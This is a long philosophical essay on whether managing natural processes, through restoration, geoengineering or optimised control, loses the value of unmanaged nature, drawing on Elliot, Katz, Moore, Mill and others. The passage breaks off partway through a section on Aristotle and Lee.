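# The value of unmanaged natural processes, and whether optimised management loses it

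## What is at stake when a natural process is managed?

Environmental ethics is the branch of philosophy that studies what people owe to the non-human world and which parts of that world have value. One of its disputes is about natural processes, such as the growth of a forest, the course of a river or the weather. Many people believe that such a process has value of its own when it runs by itself, beyond the timber, water or pleasure people get from it. The dispute took shape in the 1980s around ecological restoration, the rebuilding of damaged ecosystems. It has since spread to proposals for deliberately cooling the planet, to automated conservation, and to the prospect of AI systems that would set environmental and social outcomes.

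### Two valleys

Imagine two valleys that have the same species and look alike in every season. The animals, and the people who live nearby or visit, are equally well off in both. Nobody manages the first valley. In the second, managers constantly make small adjustments, such as diverting a little meltwater, moving some seed, or turning a herd away from a slope it would have stripped. Nobody can detect these adjustments, but without them the valley would drift into some other state. What, if anything, does the second valley lack?

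The usual reasons for preferring the first valley, such as lost species, ugliness or suffering in the second, don't apply here. The adjustments leave no trace, so they disappoint no visitors. Suppose also that the managers make no mistakes and their work costs nothing, since otherwise the first valley would be preferable on price and safety alone. Two differences remain. Human decisions help explain why the second valley is as it is, but not the first. The valleys would also respond differently to changing conditions. A run of dry years might turn the first valley's forest into grassland, whereas in the second the managers would step in and keep the trees.

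*Dimensions of Naturalness* (Siipi, 2008) describes a case similar to the second valley, a perfectly restored ecosystem. People have heavily reworked it, but ideally it has all the present-day properties of the original, so it is unnatural only in its history. Restoration can be completed, however, whereas the second valley needs continuing management.

The example deserves some distrust. Real management goes wrong and leaves marks, so a reader who feels that the second valley is worse may be reacting to dams and plantations she has seen. The feeling therefore needs a reason to support it. Scoville (2023) argues more generally, in *On the Concept of Independent Nature*, that an account of what nature is does not show, without further argument, that nature has value or how anyone should treat it.

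### Value, management and welfare

*Instrumental value* is the value a thing has as a means to something else. A valley that supplies a town with clean water has instrumental value, and a filtration plant that did the same job would have just as much. *Non-instrumental value* is the value a thing has for its own sake.

Many philosophers call this second kind "intrinsic value", but the phrase also has a stricter meaning. In the strict sense, a thing's *intrinsic value* depends only on its internal properties, not on its history or its relations to other things. The two valleys have nearly the same internal properties, so anyone who thinks the first is worth more for its own sake cannot be talking about intrinsic value in the strict sense. They must mean that history, or freedom from a controller, can add to the value that a thing has for its own sake. A widow may prize her wedding ring above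 an identical replacement, and she does not prize it as a means to anything. This example shows that the claim is coherent, but not that it is true of valleys.

*Management* is deliberate action to change the state of a system or to keep it from changing. It ranges from closing a campsite for one summer to running a national irrigation network. *Optimised management*, at the far end of that range, continuously steers a system towards the best score on a stated objective, such as a count of species or an average temperature. The second valley is under optimised management, and someone chose resemblance to an unmanaged valley as its objective when they could have chosen another.

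*Welfarism* is the view that the value of an outcome depends only on how well off the individuals in it are, and these can include animals. Since everyone in the two valleys is equally well off, a welfarist has to rank the valleys as equal. Anyone who ranks the first valley higher must either give up welfarism or show that the valleys differ in welfare after all.

An *artefact* is a thing whose existence or form results from deliberate design. Some philosophers use a narrower definition. Helena Siipi's 2003 account, as Scoville reports it, requires that people brought the thing into existence on purpose by giving it certain properties, and that those properties give it a new function. The second valley is an artefact on the broad definition, because design explains the form it keeps. It probably is not one on the narrow definition, because nobody brought the valley into existence and it has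 no obvious function that the first valley lacks. A critic who condemns managed nature as "artificial" should therefore say which definition they mean. Some things are neither natural nor artefacts, and Siipi gives pollution and sawdust as examples.

### Origin and control

*Naturalness* is the degree to which a thing or process came about and continues without human shaping, so it depends on both origin and later history. *Wildness* is the degree to which a process now runs free of anyone's control, whatever its origin. A valley that managers began to steer last week has almost no wildness, but it keeps most of its naturalness because it developed undirected for thousands of years. That naturalness will decline gradually with each year of steering.

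A place can be wild without being very natural. Scoville, drawing on the philosopher Robert Elliot, gives the example of old mine workings and overgrazed land where plants and animals have moved back in. People cleared these places, but nobody directs what grows there now. Appearance is a poor guide to how wild or natural a place is. The naturalist John Muir thought that the Indians of Yosemite had hardly touched the land, but centuries of burning, pruning and selective harvesting by the Miwok people had created the patchwork of habitats he wanted to preserve.

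The Wilderness Act of 1964 defines wilderness as "untrammeled" land, meaning free of human control, and also requires agencies to preserve its "natural conditions". Landres, Brunson and colleagues (2000), in *Naturalness and Wildness*, argue that the drafters surely saw these two goals as complementary. The goals have since come into conflict. Decades of fire suppression have filled some forests with dense undergrowth that puts the old trees at risk, acid rain has altered lakes and streams, and an introduced fungal disease has killed whitebark pines across the high country. The proposed remedies would bring these places closer to their former condition, but only by putting them under more human control. They include mechanical thinning, adding lime to the water, and planting pines that geneticists have altered to resist the disease.

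Landres and colleagues sort proposed actions by their effect on naturalness and wildness. They say managers should not manipulate habitat to push game numbers above natural levels, because that lowers both. They say managers should close and replant a worn campsite, because that raises naturalness and hardly affects wildness. Where an action would raise one quality at the other's expense, they offer considerations rather than a rule. They find intervention easier to justify if the area is small, if good reference sites exist, and if acting now will let managers interfere less later.

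Their main case is the Bandelier Wilderness in New Mexico. Heavy grazing after the railway arrived in the 1880s stripped the ground cover, which had carried frequent light fires. Without fire, trees spread, and the bare soil between them began to wash away fast enough to remove most of it in one to two hundred years. The livestock and feral burros were gone by about 1980, but the ground cover did not come back. In trials, felling some trees and leaving them on the ground increased ground cover between two and seven times. Doing this in the wilderness would mean taking chainsaws into portions of 8,000 acres and leaving visible traces for about two decades. Unlike in the two valleys, the unmanaged option here is a bad one on almost any measure except wildness. Bandelier also shows that leaving a place alone does not always return it to its earlier state.

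Managers routinely intervene in wilderness. Kaye (2021), in *Preserving the Wildness of Wilderness in the Anthropocene*, cites a study by Lucy Lieberman which found that 37% of American wilderness units had carried out ecological interventions between 2011 and 2015. The figure counts every unit that intervened at all, so it doesn't measure how heavily they did so or over how much land. Kaye, a wilderness coordinator for the US Fish and Wildlife Service in Alaska, advocates leaving some areas strictly alone. He defines wildness as freedom from the human *intent* to alter, control or manipulate a landscape. The Rewilding Institute's *Wildness* contrasts this with naturalness, which it defines as freedom from human effect. By these definitions, a remote Arctic valley that greenhouse gases have warmed is less natural than it was but still wild.

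Ridder (2007), in *An Exploration of the Value of Naturalness and Wild Nature*, finds two uses of "naturalness" in the conservation literature. Biologists apply it to species and ecosystems, which they compare with those of a benchmark date such as the start of industrialisation. Others apply it to processes that run without human intervention, a use close to what this report calls wildness. Ridder argues that deliberate intervention, rather than its physical effects, reduces naturalness in this second sense, because similar effects can also arise without people. Ridder thinks mixing the two uses causes much of the confusion over restoration, whose supporters claim to increase naturalness by intervening.

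Both qualities come in degrees. In the strictest sense that Siipi sets out, a thing is natural only if it exists and has its properties independently of human beings. Hardly anything on Earth would qualify, because air pollution and climate change reach everywhere. The writer Bill McKibben relied on a standard of this kind when he announced the "end of nature" in 1989. By that standard neither valley is natural, so it cannot distinguish between them. Conservation scientists more often use a scale, on which a lightly affected valley still differs greatly from a farm.

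To place a thing on the scale, Scoville favours a test from the philosopher Jan Deckers, which compares what happened with what could plausibly have happened without human involvement. Dairy cattle score badly, since no herd would have developed such milk yields without breeders. The second valley is harder to place. Its condition exactly matches that of an unmanaged valley, so it passes any test that looks only at outcomes. It fails if the test also requires that the plants, animals and water produced the outcome by their own responses, as Deckers's account seems to. Comparing outcomes alone cannot detect control, which is a good reason to keep wildness as a separate measure.

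A protected valley can still be wild, because people who decide to leave it alone do not decide where its river runs or which trees survive. The historian Roderick Nash, quoted in Orion's *The Wilderness Paradox*, called a designated and managed wilderness "a contradiction in terms". He had a point, since boundaries and permits are human arrangements, but wildness concerns what happens to the river and the trees.

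### Mill's dilemma

The best-known case against giving "nature" any moral weight is in *On Nature*, an 1874 essay by the English utilitarian philosopher John Stuart Mill. Mill distinguishes two main senses of the word. In the first, nature is everything that happens and all the powers that make it happen. A ship floats by the same laws as a tree blown into the water by the wind, and human work amounts to moving things to where natural forces can act on them. In the second sense, nature is only what happens without human agency.

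Mill then takes up the maxim that people ought to follow nature. He finds the advice empty in the first sense of "nature", because nobody can depart from nature and even a man who swallows poison obeys its laws. He finds it absurd in the second sense, because the whole aim of useful action is to alter and improve on the spontaneous course of things. Digging, ploughing, building and wearing clothes would all violate the maxim. Mill also thinks it immoral, because the spontaneous course of things is so cruel.

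The first half of Mill's dilemma defeats one careless argument about the two valleys. If "natural" covers everything that happens, the managers and their tools are as natural as the meltwater, so the word cannot distinguish the valleys. The second half is less damaging than it may appear, because Mill is attacking the rule that people should model their conduct on nature, and someone who values the first valley need not accept that rule. She can approve of ploughs and dentistry and still hold that something of value is lost when an unmanaged valley comes under control, even though other goods will often outweigh it. Mill does rule out the absolute view that every alteration of nature is wrong. He also leaves her to explain why freedom from human agency should count for anything.

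Mill describes the second sense of "nature" as what takes place without human agency, "or without the voluntary and intentional agency, of man". The difference between these two versions didn't matter for his purposes, but it matters now because human activity is warming the whole planet and hardly anyone intends it to.

### A climate under management

*Solar geoengineering* would make the climate partly a product of human intention. Also called solar radiation management, it means reflecting some sunlight away from the Earth to cool it. In the form researchers discuss most, *stratospheric aerosol injection*, aircraft would release reflective particles, or a gas that forms them, into the upper atmosphere. Large volcanic eruptions have a similar effect. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, the Earth cooled by roughly half a degree Celsius for a year or two. The particles fall out of the stratosphere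 within a couple of years, so operators would have to keep replacing them, and they could adjust the amount to hold a chosen temperature. The method would not remove carbon dioxide from the air or stop the oceans from growing more acidic. If operators stopped suddenly while greenhouse gas levels were still high, the warming they had been masking would return quickly.

A climate held at a chosen temperature in this way would resemble the second valley on a planetary scale, though without the guarantee that nothing goes wrong. It raises the same two questions as the valleys. The first is whether any non-instrumental value a natural process has survives deliberate management, even management good enough to leave every visible feature in place. The second is whether an account that counts only welfare can explain what would be lost, if anything. People who agree that management destroys something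 can still disagree about the second question. One might think the whole loss lies in how people feel about living in a managed world, while another might think it would remain even if nobody minded.

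## Can freedom from human design make something valuable in itself?

The view that a managed valley is worth less than an identical unmanaged one conflicts with a principle from G. E. Moore, a Cambridge philosopher of the early twentieth century. Moore used "intrinsic value" in the strict sense, in which a thing's value depends only on its internal properties, and he concluded that an exact copy of a valuable thing must be as valuable as the original.

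*A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, 1999) defines a thing's internal properties as those it has apart from its relations to anything outside it, including those it has because of its own parts. Having four seats is an internal property of a car, but having once belonged to a president isn't, because it depends on the car's relation to someone else. Freedom from human design is a relation between a valley and people, so a defender of the unmanaged valley has to explain how a relation can make something valuable for its own sake.

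### Two worlds that nobody sees

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick had claimed that no one would think it rational to aim at natural beauty that no human could ever contemplate. Moore replied in 1903 with a thought experiment about two worlds that no human has ever seen or ever could. One is as beautiful as can be imagined, with mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars in perfect proportion, and the other is a heap of filth. Moore thought it would still be better for the beautiful world to exist, and that people would have a duty to produce it if no greater good were possible. He added that in any real choice, some effect on conscious beings ought to come before mere beauty.

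If Moore is right, welfarism is false, because one world is better than the other even though it is better for no one. But readers may prefer the beautiful world partly because the heap of filth disgusts them, even though Moore stipulates that no one observes either world. He also excludes only human beings, so if contented deer live among the mountains, a welfarist who counts animals can prefer the beautiful world too.

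The test does not show whether history affects a world's value, because the two worlds look different and Moore does not say how either came about. A test of history would need two equally beautiful worlds, one shaped by ice and rivers and the other by a designer who has since died. Moore's principle allows even these worlds to differ in value. A whole world includes its own past, so the designer is part of the second world and the two are not exactly alike. A valley's managers need not be part of the valley, so two valleys with different histories could be exactly alike. One way to defend the first valley's greater value while keeping Moore's principle is therefore to say that the value belongs to a larger whole, made up of the valley and its history.

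### Valuing a thing because of a relation

Other philosophers have given up the assumption that value for a thing's own sake must rest on its internal properties.

In *Two distinctions in goodness*, first published in 1983, Korsgaard (1996) argues that the assumption treats two distinctions as one. The first is between *intrinsic* goods, which have value in themselves, and *extrinsic* goods, which get their value from another source. The second is between ends and means. Once the two distinctions are separated, a thing can be good as an end even though its value comes from outside it. Korsgaard's example is a mink coat. People who want one would not swap it for a warmer plastic parka, so they don't want it only as a means. Yet nobody would care about coats if humans did not feel the cold. Green (1996), in *Two Distinctions in Environmental Goodness*, applied Korsgaard's scheme to environmental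 philosophy, where talk of intrinsic values in nature had become common.

This does not yet show that the unmanaged valley is worth more. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen point out that the "source" of a thing's value can mean either the features that make it good or whatever explains why those features count. They compare a legal move in chess, where the position on the board makes the move legal but human conventions explain why it does. Suppose, similarly, that human desires confer value on a landscape, and that people desire it for its shapes and colours. The landscape's value then rests on its internal properties, although it comes from people. An argument that the first valley is worth more than the second must show that the first valley's history is among the features that make it good.

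Kagan (1998), in *Rethinking intrinsic value*, discusses the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. Another pen might have all the same internal properties, but Kagan suggests that Lincoln's has value as an end because of its history, and that the world would be poorer without it. He presents this cautiously, as a possibility that philosophers should leave open.

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen discuss a dress that is valued because it belonged to Princess Diana. Someone might object that the dress is only a means of feeling connected to a person one admires. They reply that a wish for connection may explain how the attitude arose without making it instrumental, since Diana's admirers do not simply find the dress useful. They say the same about the philosopher John O'Neill's example of a wilderness that is valuable because humans have not touched it. People might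 value it even if they could never visit it.

Some philosophers accept these judgements but say that what has value is a state of affairs, the existence of an untouched wilderness. Being untouched by humans is then part of what has value, so Moore's principle still holds. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen think this gets the explanation backwards, because the wilderness's existence is good only if the wilderness is. They also doubt that anyone can say which state of affairs has the value. In the case of the dress, it might be that the dress exists, that it goes on existing, or only that nobody wilfully destroys it.

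In their view, the redescription appeals mainly to people who assume that the right response to value is always to prefer or promote it. Some valuable things call for care or protection instead. Steyn (2023), in *The Value of Technology Versus Nature*, adopts a related distinction from the philosopher Ben Bradley. The kind of value Moore had in mind belongs to states of affairs, comes in degrees and can be added up, while the kind associated with Immanuel Kant belongs to objects and calls for respect without any duty to make more of them. The difference could matter in practice. Someone who wants as much untouched land as possible has a reason to empty a village and let the forest return, but someone who thinks that a wild valley calls for restraint does not. On either view, however, a thing's history can matter to its value.

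Tucker, in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, argues that the standard examples of things valuable for their own sake all fail, because such a thing can't get that value from the value of something else. The pen matters because of the good that Lincoln did with it, and the coat matters partly because it is good to be warm. The dress's value depends on the value of Diana's life, since the dress would lose its appeal if she had been a villain. Tucker concludes that these objects have sentimental value, which he treats as a separate category.

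In Langton's *Objective and Unconditioned Value* (2007), a man named Rudolph values his wedding ring for the sake of his marriage. He doesn't value it as a means, because he doesn't value it for its effects, but he doesn't value it for its own sake either. A widow who prefers her ring to an identical replacement may be in the same position. So showing that people don't treat a thing as a means isn't enough to show that it has value for its own sake. *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009) adds the question of whether people ultimately care about the object or about something larger that it contributes to.

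O'Neill's wilderness seems to escape Tucker's objection. It is supposed to be valuable because people have not touched it, and an absence is not a second valuable thing from which it could derive its value. But this makes the wilderness's value harder to explain than the dress's. The dress's history matters because Diana mattered, and nobody comparable is part of the wilderness's history. Michael Zimmerman has raised a similar doubt about rare stamps, asking why rarity should make a stamp valuable for its own sake when many of its other relational properties, such as helping people to communicate, do not. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen call this a fair worry and say that only a theory of which things actually have value could answer it. We would therefore need a separate reason to believe that the first valley is worth more.

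### The last man

In 1973 the philosopher Richard Routley (later Richard Sylvan) published the most famous argument for value in nature. Routley imagined the last survivor of a catastrophe, who sets about destroying every plant and animal he can reach. There are no other people for him to harm, and none will come after him. Routley expected readers to judge that the man acts wrongly. He thought traditional Western ethics could not explain why, because it lets people do as they please as long as they do not harm others or themselves.

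The case is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that only humans count. A welfarist who includes animals can answer it more easily, because the man cuts short animal lives that would have gone well. The philosopher Robin Attfield considered a version in which the last man has to decide whether to chop down a tree. If chopping it down also seems wrong, animal welfare can't be the whole explanation, though someone might still say that a tree has a welfare of its own.

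A critic can also say that the man's destruction is wrong because it shows spite or callousness, which people can condemn without valuing what he destroys. Routley's defenders can answer that the destruction looks callous because trees and animals deserve better. That is plausible, but a person who spends his last days smashing worthless bottles in a rage also shows a flaw of character. One way to separate the two explanations is to replace the man with an asteroid that does the same damage. Readers who think the damage is just as bad when an asteroid causes it are responding to the loss of living things, while those who object only when the man causes it are responding to his conduct and need not think that an empty planet is worse.

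At most, the case supports value in living things rather than in their freedom from design. Most people would also object if the man burned down a botanical garden, and they would probably object if he slashed the last surviving paintings in a museum.

The last man example would be more relevant if he destroyed nothing. Suppose that before he dies he instead sets up machinery that will keep a wild valley in its present condition for ever, moving seed and water as needed and never harming an animal. Some people will say he has done something regrettable, because the valley will never again take its own course. This judgement is much less secure than the one Routley relied on, and someone who doesn't already care about wildness has little reason to share it.

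### A setting larger than oneself

In *Green Political Theory* (1992), the political theorist Robert Goodin tries to explain why natural origins should matter. He argues that people want to see some sense and pattern in their lives, and that they can do so only if their lives are set in a larger context. Products of natural processes provide that context because they come from something bigger than human beings and their plans. Goodin does not require nature to be wholly untouched. He contrasts a traditional English village, whose inhabitants fit themselves into the surrounding landscape, with Los Angeles, where people have imposed their own order on the land.

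Goodin's argument seems to be about value for people. It starts from a human want, and without people there would be no lives for nature to put in context. After the last man's death, the argument would give no obvious reason to care what became of the forests. Yet Goodin resisted the conclusion that nature's value is simply a matter of human interests. He held that things have value only in relation to human beings, but also that natural things have it because of their history. The chess example allows for both claims, since a human need would explain why natural history matters, and a particular forest would still be valuable because of its history.

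The two valleys show that the argument is ambiguous. People in the second valley don't know about the managers, so they feel their lives have a setting beyond human control. They have lost nothing if only that feeling matters, but they have lost something without noticing if it matters that the setting really is beyond human control. Goodin needs the second reading if natural origins are to matter in themselves. On that reading, the inhabitants lack a real relation to the world, much as a person with false friends lacks friendship. But the loss is still theirs, and it would not occur in a valley where nobody lived and which nobody cared about.

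The argument's weakest step is the claim that *nature* has to supply the larger context. A religion, a scientific tradition or a cathedral that took two centuries to build is also larger than any one life. Goodin can reply that human beings made the cathedral and the science, so these connect a person only to more people. But his first two premises require only something larger than the individual, and he needs a further argument to show that it must be larger than humanity. Even if it must, the night sky might be enough, since the stars are outside human control and would still provide a larger context if people managed every valley on Earth.

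### Is there any untouched nature left?

The argument so far depends on some places being free of human design. In *The Trouble with Wilderness*, a 1995 essay, the historian William Cronon argued that wilderness is largely a cultural invention. American parks looked empty because governments had removed the people who lived there. Cronon also worried that admiring remote and supposedly pristine places leads people to neglect the nature around their homes. In 1989, the Indian historian Ramachandra Guha had made a related criticism. When conservationists brought the American ideal to India by setting up tiger reserves, poor villagers lost their land, which Guha saw as a transfer of resources from the poor to the rich.

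In *Valuing Naturalness in the "Anthropocene"*, Hettinger (2014) argues against the claim that nothing natural remains. The "Anthropocene" is a proposed geological age in which humans dominate the Earth. Hettinger accepts the evidence for this dominance. People use more than half of all surface fresh water, for example, and one study found that less than a fifth of the land had escaped direct human influence. But Hettinger argues that influencing a thing is different from creating it. People have not produced sunlight, photosynthesis or the diversity of life, and someone who cleans up a polluted river is not responsible for the river's ability to support fish.

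Hettinger also treats naturalness as a matter of degree. His example is city parks, which people have shaped heavily. Visitors still value them largely for their remaining naturalness, and would value them much less if the trees were plastic and the birds genetically engineered. He regards "pristine nature" as a straw man, since people who defend natural places know that humans have affected them. He also thinks that naturalness can return to a place when human control and influence decrease, even if the place does not go back to an earlier condition.

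The park example doesn't settle the question, because plastic trees also differ from real ones in their internal properties. They don't grow, shed leaves or feed insects, and a visitor could dislike them for those reasons alone. A better test would compare an oak that a gardener planted with an identical oak that grew from an acorn a jay had buried. Some visitors would prefer the jay's oak, but probably much less strongly than they prefer real trees to plastic ones.

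Hettinger also argues that human expansion makes the remaining naturalness more precious, because rarity increases the value of things that are already good. This reverses the usual inference that we should stop caring about naturalness because little of it is left. However, as Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen observe, each of Napoleon's hats might be worth much less if many of them survived, but nobody would burn hats to improve the world's stock. Likewise, the last wild valley may be worth more than any one of a hundred wild valleys, but less than the hundred together. Rarity gives a reason to protect what is left, but it can't show that naturalness was good in the first place, and Hettinger does not claim that it can.

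Treating naturalness as a matter of degree answers the argument that naturalness can't matter because no place is perfectly natural. It also fits well with Cronon's own view that a tree in a garden can be as wild as a tree in a remote forest. But it doesn't answer Guha's complaint, which is about who bears the burdens of conservation. Anyone who defends the value of wild places has to accept that the claims of people who live there can outweigh that value.

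If freedom from human shaping adds value, she also has to accept the awkward consequence that centuries of burning and harvesting by the Miwok made Yosemite less valuable in that one respect. Treating naturalness as a matter of degree makes this loss smaller but does not remove it. She can add that the same practices brought other goods, including habitats that would not otherwise have existed.

### Smallpox was natural too

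The smallpox virus evolved without human design. Its more severe form killed roughly three in ten of the people who caught it. A worldwide vaccination campaign wiped out the disease, which the World Health Organization declared eradicated in 1980, and hardly anyone regrets this. One objection to the idea that freedom from human design makes a thing valuable is that it implies eradicating smallpox destroyed something of value.

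One reply is to accept the conclusion but deny that it matters. On this view, smallpox had a little value as an undesigned process, but the suffering it caused far outweighed that value. The reply is consistent but hard to believe, because a doctor who regretted the lost wildness of smallpox would seem to have misunderstood something.

More plausibly, freedom from design adds value only to things that are good for other reasons. Langton describes Kant's view of happiness in a similar way. Happiness is good only when the person who has it also has a good will, so a villain's happiness is not good at all. Similarly, undesigned origins might add value to a forest, which already has living things and beauty, but add none to a plague. Hettinger includes the same condition in his remark about rarity. Official stocks of the smallpox virus survive in only two laboratories, in the United States and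 Russia, but nobody thinks this rarity makes the virus valuable.

With this second reply, the defender can still say that the unmanaged valley's freedom from design is valuable, because the valley has plenty of other good features. But the defender can no longer say that freedom from design is good wherever it occurs. The defender must also say which other features a thing needs, and people will disagree about hard cases, such as a wildfire that kills old trees and opens the ground for new ones.

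### Could technology have the greater value?

In the arguments so far, human design at best leaves a thing's value unchanged. Steyn argues instead that technology has intrinsic value, and that where this conflicts with the intrinsic value of nature, technology's should take priority. He complains that philosophers of technology usually ask whether it is neutral or inherently harmful, and rarely consider that it might be good for its own sake, as many people think art and knowledge are. Steyn, who wrote his doctoral thesis while working as a British civil servant, reports meeting people in government who wanted public money for space travel and quantum computing whether or not there was a clear public benefit.

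The enthusiasm Steyn describes shows that some people value technology in this way, but they could be mistaken, as could people who love wild rivers. His challenge is stronger when combined with the argument about relations. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen think that an original painting may be valuable for its own sake partly because of its causal relation to the artist. In that case a human maker adds value to the painting, and could add value to a spacecraft too. The general theory allows this as readily as it allows a valley to gain value from having no designer, so it gives no reason to favour the valley. The second valley might even be more valuable, because keeping a whole landscape in balance without leaving a trace would be an extraordinary technical achievement.

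A defender of the first valley can accept that both technology and nature have value, since this does not establish either Steyn's ranking or the opposite one. Hettinger's point about rarity also favours the valley at present, because engineered places are multiplying while wild ones disappear. That point would weaken if wild land became common again.

She can also question whether the second valley has the kind of value that people find in good technology. A bridge or a telescope does something new, and its admirers can see the skill in it. The managers of the second valley use their skill to copy what would be there without them, and they hide that they have done so. Robert Elliot compares restored landscapes with forged paintings to examine whether a faithful copy is worth less than its original.

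## Does a restored landscape keep the value of the original?

### The mining company's promise

Elliot, in *Faking Nature* (1982), imagines a company that wants to mine beach sand for rutile, a titanium ore. Mining would strip the vegetation and destroy the dunes. Everyone, including the company, agrees that the dunes have value apart from their usefulness. The company therefore promises to rebuild them afterwards and says any loss will be temporary. Elliot calls the idea behind this promise the *restoration thesis*, which holds that creating something of equal value later makes up for destroying something valuable now.

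Such promises featured in a real dispute over sand mining on Fraser Island in Australia. Doug Anthony, the deputy prime minister, suggested that mining could resume once the public knew more about the companies' reclamation work. The official inquiry disagreed, on the grounds that even successful replanting would be irrelevant if the aim was to protect a natural area.

Elliot thinks that restoration usually fails in practice, but for the sake of argument he supposes that it succeeds so well that a close inspection would reveal no trace of the mine. His argument then runs as follows:

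1. An object's value can depend partly on how it came to exist, as well as on its present properties.
2. Dunes like these are valuable partly because they came about without human shaping.
3. The rebuilt dunes, however accurate, are the product of human contrivance.
4. So the rebuilt dunes lack part of the value of the originals.

The company's engineer might reply, like Moore, that an exact copy must be as valuable as the original. Elliot says this begs the question, because it assumes that a thing's history can't affect its value. But he still needs a reason to think that it does, and he turns to works of art for one.

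### The comparison with forgery

Elliot imagines three cases in which an object's origin affects how much he values it, even though he could not see the difference. In the first, the local council wants to lay a sewer where a fragile sculpture stands in his garden, and offers him an exact replica as compensation. In the second, someone promises him a Vermeer for his birthday and gives him a perfect copy of a lost one. In the third, he treasures a delicate carving until he learns that its maker used the bone of a person killed for the purpose.

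These examples support the first premise better than the second. A Vermeer and Diana's dress both have an admired person in their history, but the dunes do not. The bone carving shows that a terrible origin can spoil a thing, but not that an undesigned origin improves one.

Elliot accepts that judging a painting involves judging the artist's intentions, and that nature is not a work of art. He replies that people also bring knowledge to their judgements of landscapes. He had long admired a stand of mountain ash, a tall eucalypt, for its straight and evenly spaced trees. He valued it less after he learned that the trees were so uniform because people had planted them to replace a forest lost to fire.

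The story shows that beliefs about a forest's origin change how people see it, but not that they should change it. Someone may enjoy a wine less after learning that it was cheap, and most of us would call that a mistake. Elliot's best reason for treating the forest differently is that wild forests and rivers are "representative of the world outside our dominion". This reason resembles Goodin's argument about a setting larger than oneself, and it will mainly persuade readers who already care whether a world outside human control exists.

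The word "fake" is also misleading, because a forger passes off a copy as the original, whereas the mining company is open about its plans. Light (1998), in *Restoration of Art and Restoration of Nature*, rejects the analogy with forgery. Repairing a damaged painting may be a closer comparison, since nobody calls a cleaned and patched Vermeer a fake. But a conservator keeps most of the original canvas, while the company would keep hardly any of the original dunes. Elliot can drop the word without losing his argument, because the birthday copy is disappointing even when the giver is honest about it.

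Elliot also thinks that restoration would do harm even if it were kept secret. He argues that if a thief swapped his Vermeer for a perfect replica, he would lose something even if he never found out. He imagines a wilderness lover called John, who is deceived three times. First, a machine gives John the experience of hiking through a wilderness that isn't there. Kidnappers then leave him among plastic trees. Finally, they take him to a living forest that people replanted after strip mining, and he believes it is untouched. Elliot thinks that John is cheated each time, although the replanted forest has incomparably more value than the plastic one. But John wants the forest to have a certain history, so the example does not show that its history would matter if nobody cared about it.

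### What Elliot concedes

Elliot concludes in the 1982 paper that the lost value is one consideration among several, and that the others may justify the mine. He thinks the tall trees, complex ecosystems and diversity of species that restored land can still have are all worth having. He says that making a barren landscape richer may be a good thing, and that environmentalists would welcome work that let fish return to a polluted river. He also advises opponents of mining to argue first that restoration doesn't work, because that will persuade people whatever they value.

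The timing of the promise also matters. The mining company offers restoration as a reason to let it destroy dunes that are still intact. Light calls this kind of restoration malicious, and thinks it needs a separate moral assessment from the repair of damage already done. Elliot's argument applies most directly to the company's offer, made while the dunes can still be kept. Once they are gone, the choice is between a mined site and a repaired one.

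Elliot took a stronger position in his later book, also called *Faking Nature* (1997). He argued that naturalness gives every natural thing some non-instrumental value, and that so little naturalness remains that no gain of another kind could compensate for losing more. The first claim is open to the smallpox objection, since it implies that even the virus has some value. The second goes well beyond Hettinger's point that rarity makes the remaining naturalness more precious. Taken literally, it seems to rule out clearing a small wild wood for any other good, however great. The 1982 paper's view that other values can outweigh naturalness is easier to defend.

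### Katz's artefacts

The American philosopher Eric Katz makes a stronger claim than either version of Elliot's. In *The Big Lie* (1992), he argues that restored land is an artefact that people design for human ends, which makes it a different kind of thing from the original. He also objects to restoration itself, which he thinks expresses a dream of dominating nature.

Katz (1993) argues in *Artefacts and Functions* that an artefact exists only because somebody had a purpose for it. Natural things have no purpose in this sense, since nobody designed the mountain lion to keep down the number of deer. Katz applies this distinction to a proposal by Chris Maser, a former government scientist who wanted foresters to imitate natural forests instead of running plantations. Katz replies that Maser's forest would still serve a human plan, so it would be an artefact even if the foresters' only purpose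 was to replicate a natural forest and the result looked the same and followed the same ecological principles.

Katz then extends Kant's principle that we must never treat moral subjects merely as means. He argues that natural things can be ends in themselves because they exist independently of human projects. A forest or a river is autonomous when nobody designs or controls it, and people dominate it when they alter it to suit themselves. Katz accepts that farming, engineering and medicine are generally not evil, and he doesn't claim to say when intervention is justified.

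The charge of domination is hard to apply to a dune, because domination normally means overriding someone's will and a dune has none. Katz says that domination blocks a natural system's free and unplanned development, but then whether a restoration counts as domination depends on what people keep doing to the site. *On the Ethical Significance of Ecological Restoration* (King, 2019) defends restoration as collaboration with the non-human world. That seems a fair description of a project in which people remove a dam and let plants grow back on their own, but "domination" fits better when a crew decides every year which plants may live there.

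Katz's account of artefacts has a more serious problem. He admits that a human purpose isn't enough to make something an artefact, because a planned child is not an artefact. So he needs to say what else makes a restored forest one. The forest can grow and change by itself, as a child can, so that can't be the difference. Katz might say that a forest has a function and a child does not, but restorers may want only for the forest to exist and flourish, as parents may for their child.

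Katz applies the idea even to saplings grown from Anne Frank's tree. The tree, a horse chestnut behind the house in Amsterdam where she hid from the Nazis, fell in a storm in 2010. Ten of its saplings were to go to sites around the world. In *Anne Frank's Tree* (2015), Katz calls them "artifactual products" because people raised them to replace the original. He is right that the planters have given the saplings a meaning, but each one grows like any other chestnut and would keep growing if everyone forgot why it was there.

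Katz nevertheless wants damaged places repaired. He says Exxon should clean up the Alaskan waters and land it polluted, and calls this "making the best of a bad situation and cleaning up our mess". Hettinger, in his teaching notes on *The Big Lie*, questions whether Katz's argument allows this. If restoration turns nature into an artefact, Katz can support the clean-up for the sake of people but apparently not for nature's own sake. Katz could perhaps reply that removing oil is different from designing a shoreline. He has since applied his argument to the climate, in *Geoengineering, Restoration, and the Construction of Nature* (2015).

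### Aristotle and Lee on the natural and the artefactual

Katz's claim rests on a definition that goes back to Aristotle. In the *Physics*, a natural thing contains its own source of movement and rest, where movement includes growth and other kinds of change. The source of an artefact's production is outside it, in a maker. The philosopher Keekok Lee updates the definition in *The natural and the artefactual* (1999). Lee defines the natural as whatever does not result from deliberate human intervention, design and creation, and the artefactual as whatever embodies "a human intentional structure".

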